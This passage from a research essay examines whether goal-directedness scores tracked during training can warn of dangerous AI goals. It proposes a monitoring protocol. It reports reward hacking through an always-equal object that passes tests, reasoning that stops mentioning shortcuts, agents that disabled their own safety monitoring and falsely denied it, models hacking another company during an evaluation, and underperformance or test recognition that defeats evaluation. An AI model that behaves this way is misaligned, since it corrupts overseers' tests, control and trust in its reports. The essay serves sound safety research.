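| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model's solutions suggested that shortcuts had become more common during the run, even though its vocabulary suggested a large improvement. If the 26% reflects a real rise in shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that training on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions.

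This is only an analogy for goal-directedness scores, because the training pressure was on what the model wrote, and a model can change what it writes about a shortcut and still take it. To lower its MEG for a target, a model has to change how it affects that target in the situations where somebody measures it, and the developers might want that change.

But training could also lower the score by more than it reduces the model's goal-directedness. The model might pursue the same end through a variable outside the target, or add noise to its behaviour where this barely hinders the goal. It might also behave well only in situations that resemble the ones used for scoring. If a model pursues a goal in every situation and training removes that behaviour from the 90% that developers score, they will measure a fall of 100%, although the model still pursues the goal in the other 10%. Developers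 could detect some of these problems by scoring the model on situations and targets not used in training.

### Which scores are hard to fake

A high maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) score is good evidence that a system can and does bring about an outcome, because reliably achieving something difficult takes ability. This holds if the observer chose a difficult outcome in advance and kept the system's own actions out of the target. A low score is much weaker evidence, because noise, the wrong target and deliberate restraint can all produce it. A reflex that happens to produce the outcome can also get a high score.

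Comparing agents with devices guards against mistaking a reflex for a goal, but only if the devices include that reflex. Adaptation tests guard against this better, because a habit or a lookup table can't adjust to a change that neither the system nor its designers anticipated. They also help identify the goal, since a system that seeks warmth will follow the warm end of the corridor when that end moves. Failing an adaptation test is less informative than passing one, because the system may not have noticed the change or may be hiding its goal.

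GD is the best of these measures at separating low ability from low effort, and it works well for a system that pursues its goal only some of the time. It is also the easiest to inflate, because a system can raise its score by doing worse on the subtasks. Observers can make this harder by testing abilities in several unrelated ways and by reporting the raw performance next to the ratio. Measuring the consistency of choices averages out random noise if there are enough questions, but a model can answer from an invented ranking as easily as from its real one.

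Kosoy's measures exclude copied utility functions, simple reflexes and special performances in tests, but they are the only measures here that can't be computed. Among the usable measures, the most convincing evidence of goal-directedness would be a high MEG for a target chosen in advance, together with correct adjustment to changes the system hadn't met before. Low scores are weaker evidence that a system isn't goal-directed, because a system that can tell tests from ordinary use could produce a low score on any of the usable measures.

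## Whether a score could warn of dangerous goals during training

Developers save copies of a model, called *checkpoints*, at intervals during training. They could compute a goal-directedness score for each checkpoint and investigate or stop training if the score rises. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* suggests that developers who want more autonomous agents could try to raise such a score, while those who worry about these agents could monitor it for safety.

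The safety use depends on five claims:

1. The dangers in question come only from systems that pursue goals.
2. A goal shows in a model's behaviour before it does serious harm.
3. Behaviour in tests is a good guide to behaviour after release.
4. The score separates dangerous goals from useful competence.
5. Developers can compute the score for their most capable models in time to act on it.

### Whether the dangers require a goal

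According to Everitt and colleagues, an AI system will use unethical or unsafe means towards a long-term goal only if it is excessively goal-directed. Acquiring resources, deceiving people and seeking power help with almost any goal, but a system without goals would have no reason to do these things. Xu and Rivera also call goal-directed behaviour a prerequisite for pursuing unintended goals. They consider it particularly dangerous if a model deceives its developers during training to stop them from changing its goal.

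For dangers like these, the claim is true almost by definition, but other dangers don't require the system to have a goal of its own. Someone could use an obedient model to write malware, or a model could give confident but wrong medical advice. A route planner has no goal of its own, yet people who follow its plans blindly can come to harm. A goal-directedness score might not rise in any of these cases.

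Coherence arguments might seem to show that very capable systems must be goal-directed anyway. Suppose a mouse prefers cheddar to brie, brie to gouda, and gouda to cheddar, and will give up a crumb to swap its cheese for one it prefers. If it starts with cheddar, it will swap to gouda, then to brie, then back to cheddar, and will have lost three crumbs. A capable system would avoid such losses.

Shah's objection that consistency rules out no behaviour applies here too. Even the mouse that trades in circles is consistent if it values trading in circles.

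*comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* accepts this argument as technically sound but distinguishes between systems that we *can* describe as maximising utility and systems that we can *usefully* describe that way. A utility function for a robot that only twitches doesn't help anyone predict what the robot will do. When such a description helps, the system will seem goal-directed. MEG and the comparison of agents with devices are both attempts to measure how much it helps. Shah's objection strengthens the case for measuring, because if every capable system had to be goal-directed, developers could infer goal-directedness from capability and wouldn't need a score.

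AI Impacts argues that coherence arguments still imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour, even if they don't guarantee it. Reinforcement learning is a plausible source of this force. When training rewards results, a mouse that wastes crumbs by trading in circles gets less reward than one that doesn't, so training tends to remove this behaviour. The reward also ties the mouse's behaviour to outcomes, which consistency alone doesn't do. How much this happens in language models is an empirical question. Larger models make more consistent choices, but a model that ranks options consistently isn't necessarily motivated to act on that ranking.

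### Whether the goal shows before it does harm

MacDermott and colleagues' theorem about instrumental goals gives some support to the idea of early warning, because a system directed at an outcome next week must also be directed at tomorrow's state. But a goal may affect very few of a model's decisions.

The system discussed earlier makes one crucial choice reliably and 999 trivial ones by tossing a coin. Even if the evaluator knows which choice matters, the goal adds at most 0.0007 nats to the average score per choice. If the evaluator doesn't know and scores every choice for the same goal, the success rate will be 50.05% and the average score only about 0.0000005 nats.

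Even the larger figure means little by itself, because a model that makes the important choice at random, with equal odds, will also appear to add 0.69 nats. MEG scores seeking an outcome and avoiding it equally, and a single choice always fits one or the other perfectly.

The evaluator needs to see the situation where the goal would matter several times. If the model makes the predicted choice five times out of five, the odds favour the goal over a coin toss by 2⁵ = 32 to 1. Seeing the situation five times takes about 5,000 choices if the evaluator samples ordinary behaviour, but only five if the evaluator can set it up. For goals that rarely affect behaviour, guessing when they would matter is more useful than collecting a lot of data.

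Setting up the situation can be difficult. If the suspected goal is to escape human control, evaluators don't want to give the model a real opportunity, so they must simulate one, and the model may recognise the simulation. Its first real opportunity might then come after release.

### Whether tests predict behaviour elsewhere

A model may also behave differently after release without intending to deceive. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how well an observer can predict how an agent will act in a new environment from its behaviour in a familiar one.

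The basic assumptions favour the observer. The agent has a *world model*, a set of beliefs about what causes what, and always makes the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. It has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the training environment. The observer sees the outcome of every possible decision there, including its utility, which ranges from 0 to 1. The question is whether the observer can rule out any decision by the agent once the environment changes.

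In the paper's main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. The result also depends on the patient's blood pressure, which has two levels, 0 and 1. Patients fall into five equally common types, which neither the system nor the observer can tell apart directly. After the system is released, every patient also takes a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. The table shows which treatments work for each type. Its last two columns show the predictions of two world models that both agree with all the training data.

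| Type of patient | Level in training | What works in training | What works at level 1, first world model | What works at level 1, second world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | 0 | B | neither | A |
| 3 | 0 | A | B | A |
| 4 | 1 | both | both | both |
| 5 | 0 | neither | B | A |
| Overall success | | A 40%, B 60% | A 20%, B 80% | A 80%, B 40% |

A system with the first world model would choose B after release, while a system with the second would choose A. The observer cannot tell from the training data which world model the system has.

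The data limit how much better the system could believe one treatment to be. Types 1 and 4 were already at level 1, so the second drug changes nothing for them. B works for both types and A for only one, which gives B an advantage of 0.2 when averaged over all patients. The data don't show how the other 60% would respond at level 1. If only A works for them, B's overall advantage is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, and if only B works for them, it is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The system could believe that the advantage is anywhere in this range, which includes zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

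The observer could rule out A if more than two-thirds of the training patients had been at level 1, with the same success rates among them. The range narrows as the conditions that the system will meet after release become more common in the training data.

Bellot and colleagues also calculate what happens when the observer knows less or the environment changes in other ways. Each figure in the table is a lower limit on one treatment's advantage over the other. The observer could rule out a treatment only if the lower limit on the other's advantage were above zero.

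| Situation | Lower limit for B's advantage | Lower limit for A's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| As described above | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The system's beliefs about training may be slightly wrong (probabilities off by up to 0.1) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The system has a different goal, which it achieves in at least 90% of the cases where the treatment works | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| 90% of the new patients are at level 1, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
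| Something unknown changes about blood pressure | −1 | −1 |

An observer can narrow the limits by watching a system that is competent in several environments, or by knowing something about the causes at work, such as whether a hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery. If the system ignores small differences in utility, the observer needs stronger evidence to rule anything out.

The case of a different goal is the most relevant to safety. If the observer can't assume any connection between the system's real goal and the utility in the data, both limits fall to −1 and the observer can't predict anything. The CoinRun agents that learned the wrong goal show how this can happen.

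These are limits on what an observer can *prove*. A world model that would lead a system to choose A may still be unlikely, and an observer who assumes that systems learn simple world models could predict more. But the observer needs evidence other than the behaviour to support that assumption. A score from tests is therefore most informative about situations that resemble the tests, and much less informative about a model that gains new tools or new kinds of users after release.

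### Whether a rise means danger

Users want an agent to keep working when a program fails or a page won't load, and developers train agents to do so. If the training works, the agent's goal-directedness score on assigned tasks will rise, so developers can't treat every rise as a warning of dangerous goals.

A rise in a goal-directedness score may be only weak evidence of a dangerous goal. Suppose, for illustration, that one training run in 50 produces a dangerous goal, and that the score rises in 90% of those runs. It also rises in 60% of harmless runs, because the models become more diligent. Out of 1,000 runs, 18 dangerous ones and 588 harmless ones would show a rise, so a rise would increase the probability of danger only from 2% to 3%. A score that measures how strongly a model pursues a goal nobody assigned might rise in only 5% of harmless runs. If it still rose in 90% of dangerous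 runs, a rise would increase the probability to 27%.

Even after an incident, it can be hard to tell persistence from a dangerous goal. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. In both, an agent doing routine software work considered whether to leave safety monitoring in place, but interpreted ordinary instructions as permission to weaken it. One of the agents then falsely told the user that it hadn't removed the monitor. OpenAI suggested the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but said it didn't yet have a "satisfying explanation".

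A high score for the assigned task would be consistent with an agent so intent on finishing that it removes anything that seems to be in its way, or with one that wants to avoid monitoring and uses the task as an excuse. The false statement is some evidence that the agent wanted to hide what it did, but an agent may also deny an action because it has lost track of what it did.

Evaluators could distinguish these explanations by varying whether the agent can read the instructions as a reason to touch the monitor. Suppose an over-persistent agent removes the monitor in 30% of runs when it can read them that way and in 1% when it can't, while an agent that wants to avoid monitoring removes it in 30% of runs either way. If the instructions give no such reason and the agent leaves the monitor alone in all 20 runs, the odds shift by a factor of about 1,000 in favour of over-persistence. This assumes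 that the agent doesn't recognise the test.

Over-persistence can still be dangerous. In one case, the agent turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team, which left the team less protected whatever the agent's motive. Developers therefore also need to measure how far a model will go for a goal a user assigned.

One way to look for dangerous goals during training would be to use tasks where the best result requires breaking a rule. Suppose a model has to make money in a simulated business, and the best honest strategy achieves 60% of the improvement over random choices that fraud does. If the estimate of the model's ability includes what it could earn through fraud, an honest model's goal-directedness (GD) score for making money can't be above 0.6. A rise to 0.9 would be alarming, even though the model was pursuing the goal in its prompt.

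### What researchers have tracked so far

Nobody seems to have published a study that tracks any of these goal-directedness scores across the checkpoints of a language model, whether frontier or smaller. Everitt et al. and Arghal et al. tested only finished models. Xu and Rivera report that their classifier became better at detecting sparse and dense fine-tuning with more training steps. That result concerns how easily the classifier could recognise a training method, so it doesn't show that any model was becoming more goal-directed.

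Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) came closest to answering this question in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They studied *reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward without doing what its developers intended*. They trained open-weight models to solve programming problems and rewarded each program according to the share of tests it passed. The set of tests was incomplete and had three loopholes, one of which let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to any answer.

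At each checkpoint, the researchers asked the model whether a given program really solved its problem, whether it would pass the tests, and how a program might pass without solving the problem. Two other language models rated the answers from 0 to 5. In the main analysis, the pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 0.86. The pass rate on a complete set of tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12.

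The ratings rose before reward hacking became common. The model first got better at judging whether a program was correct, then at predicting what the tests would accept, and then at finding loopholes. Checkpoints with high ratings but little visible hacking tended to precede checkpoints with frequent hacking. The ratings also correlated with misaligned behaviour in tests unrelated to programming.

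For example, on one sorting problem, the model sorted the list at step 20. At step 40, it used the object that equals everything and seemed to treat this as a correct solution. By step 140, it used the same trick but wrote that it didn't solve the problem and that the tests would accept it anyway.

This is encouraging evidence that a warning sign can appear before the harmful behaviour. But Beigi and colleagues measured an ability to reason about the tests, and they point out that a model can also use this ability to write programs that satisfy both the tests and the real task. A rise in this ability is therefore as ambiguous as a rise in GD. The researchers also knew what to ask because they knew which loopholes existed.

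They found that the ability could outlast the behaviour. When they switched to rewarding programs on the complete tests, the hacking largely stopped but the ratings stayed high, and the hacking quickly returned when they switched back. Developers who tracked only the rate of hacking would have thought the problem had gone away.

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compares checkpoints by how training changes their weights. In a run without reward hacking, the main directions of change at steps 20 and 80 had an average similarity of about 0.8 out of 1. In a run with reward hacking, the similarity was roughly 0.2 lower. This comparison doesn't require guessing the model's goal, but a change of direction could have many causes.

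Developers must also distinguish a real trend from the peculiarities of one training run. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) compares models that learned reward hacking under different conditions. Its main error bars pool the test results from all the runs in each condition, which can understate how much the runs differ. An appendix therefore repeats the analysis with each run as a single data point. There are 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and two of them put the five highest scores in one group and the five lowest in the other, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. With two runs in each group, it would be 2/6, or 0.33. A developer that trains its largest model only once can't make this comparison, and would have to estimate the normal variation from smaller models or by repeating cheaper stages of training.

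Computing some measures throughout training is feasible. Everitt and colleagues needed about 800 runs per model to measure GD. Doing this at 50 checkpoints would take about 40,000 runs, which a large developer could probably manage. MEG would be practical only in small environments built for the purpose. GD would be unreliable at early checkpoints because it measures a model's effort against its ability, and a model that can do little better than random has almost no ability.

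Some developers already have a step in their process where they could use a score. According to OpenAI's *safety overview gpt 6 astra*, the company now requires an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. But this may be too late for some dangers. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's models hacked into another company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation. To prevent such incidents, developers would have to compute the score before any evaluation in which the model could reach real systems.

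### A defensible protocol

Evaluators should choose the tasks, the candidate goals and the size of rise that counts as an alarm before training starts. They should then use the same tasks at every checkpoint, so that a change in the score comes from the model. The score is easier to interpret if the model can see everything relevant to the task. Arghal and colleagues found that language-model agents, including frontier models, did badly in mazes they could see only in part and often retraced their steps. This made it hard to tell whether the agents lacked ability or goal-directedness.

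The candidate goals should include several that nobody assigned, such as gaining extra permissions, avoiding monitoring or pleasing whoever grades the work. Past incidents are a good source of ideas. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. For each candidate, the evaluators could build tasks with two equally good solutions, only one of which also serves the unassigned goal. Matched tasks in which neither solution serves that goal would show how often the model chooses each one anyway, as the mazes without a key did for Arghal and colleagues.

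Evaluators should also change the consequences of the model's actions. If a model takes extra permissions because they help with its task, evaluators can expect it to stop taking them when they no longer help. Bellot and colleagues' results suggest that evaluators should concentrate on the conditions likely to change after release.

Interpreting the results requires separate tests of each ability. The table gives the most natural interpretation of some patterns, though none of these interpretations is conclusive.

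| Tests of ability | GD on assigned tasks | Score for an unassigned goal | Natural interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | Steady | Steady | The model is more skilled |
| Steady | Rises | Steady | It tries harder at assigned tasks |
| Fall | Rises | Steady | It may be underperforming on the ability tests |
| Steady or rise | Any | Rises, and persists when the goal no longer helps with the task | It may have acquired a goal of its own |

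Testing many goals at many checkpoints will produce false alarms. With 20 candidate goals and 50 checkpoints, there are 1,000 comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, evaluators should expect about 50 false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm during training below 5%, they could limit the chance in each comparison to 1 in 20,000. They would then need about 700 runs per goal at each checkpoint to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in how often a model chooses one of two equal solutions. They could use fewer runs by setting a less strict threshold and repeating the test whenever it raises an alarm.

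If the score raises an alarm, developers should investigate the model more closely, including its internal activations, and place tighter restrictions on what it can do. They shouldn't train the model to lower the score, because that could remove the warning without removing the goal.

Finally, the evaluators need to check that the method can detect a goal. They could train some copies of a smaller model to pursue a known hidden goal and other copies on similar data without the goal, then have colleagues test all the copies without knowing which are which. Five copies of each kind would be enough to make a perfect separation convincing. Some copies should pursue the goal in only a small share of situations, because rarely pursued goals are the hardest to detect.

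A steady score for the real model is some evidence that it has no similar goal, but only if the colleagues can find the planted goals. Even then, a planted goal may be easier to find than one that emerges during ordinary training, especially if the real model is more capable than the copies and better at recognising tests.
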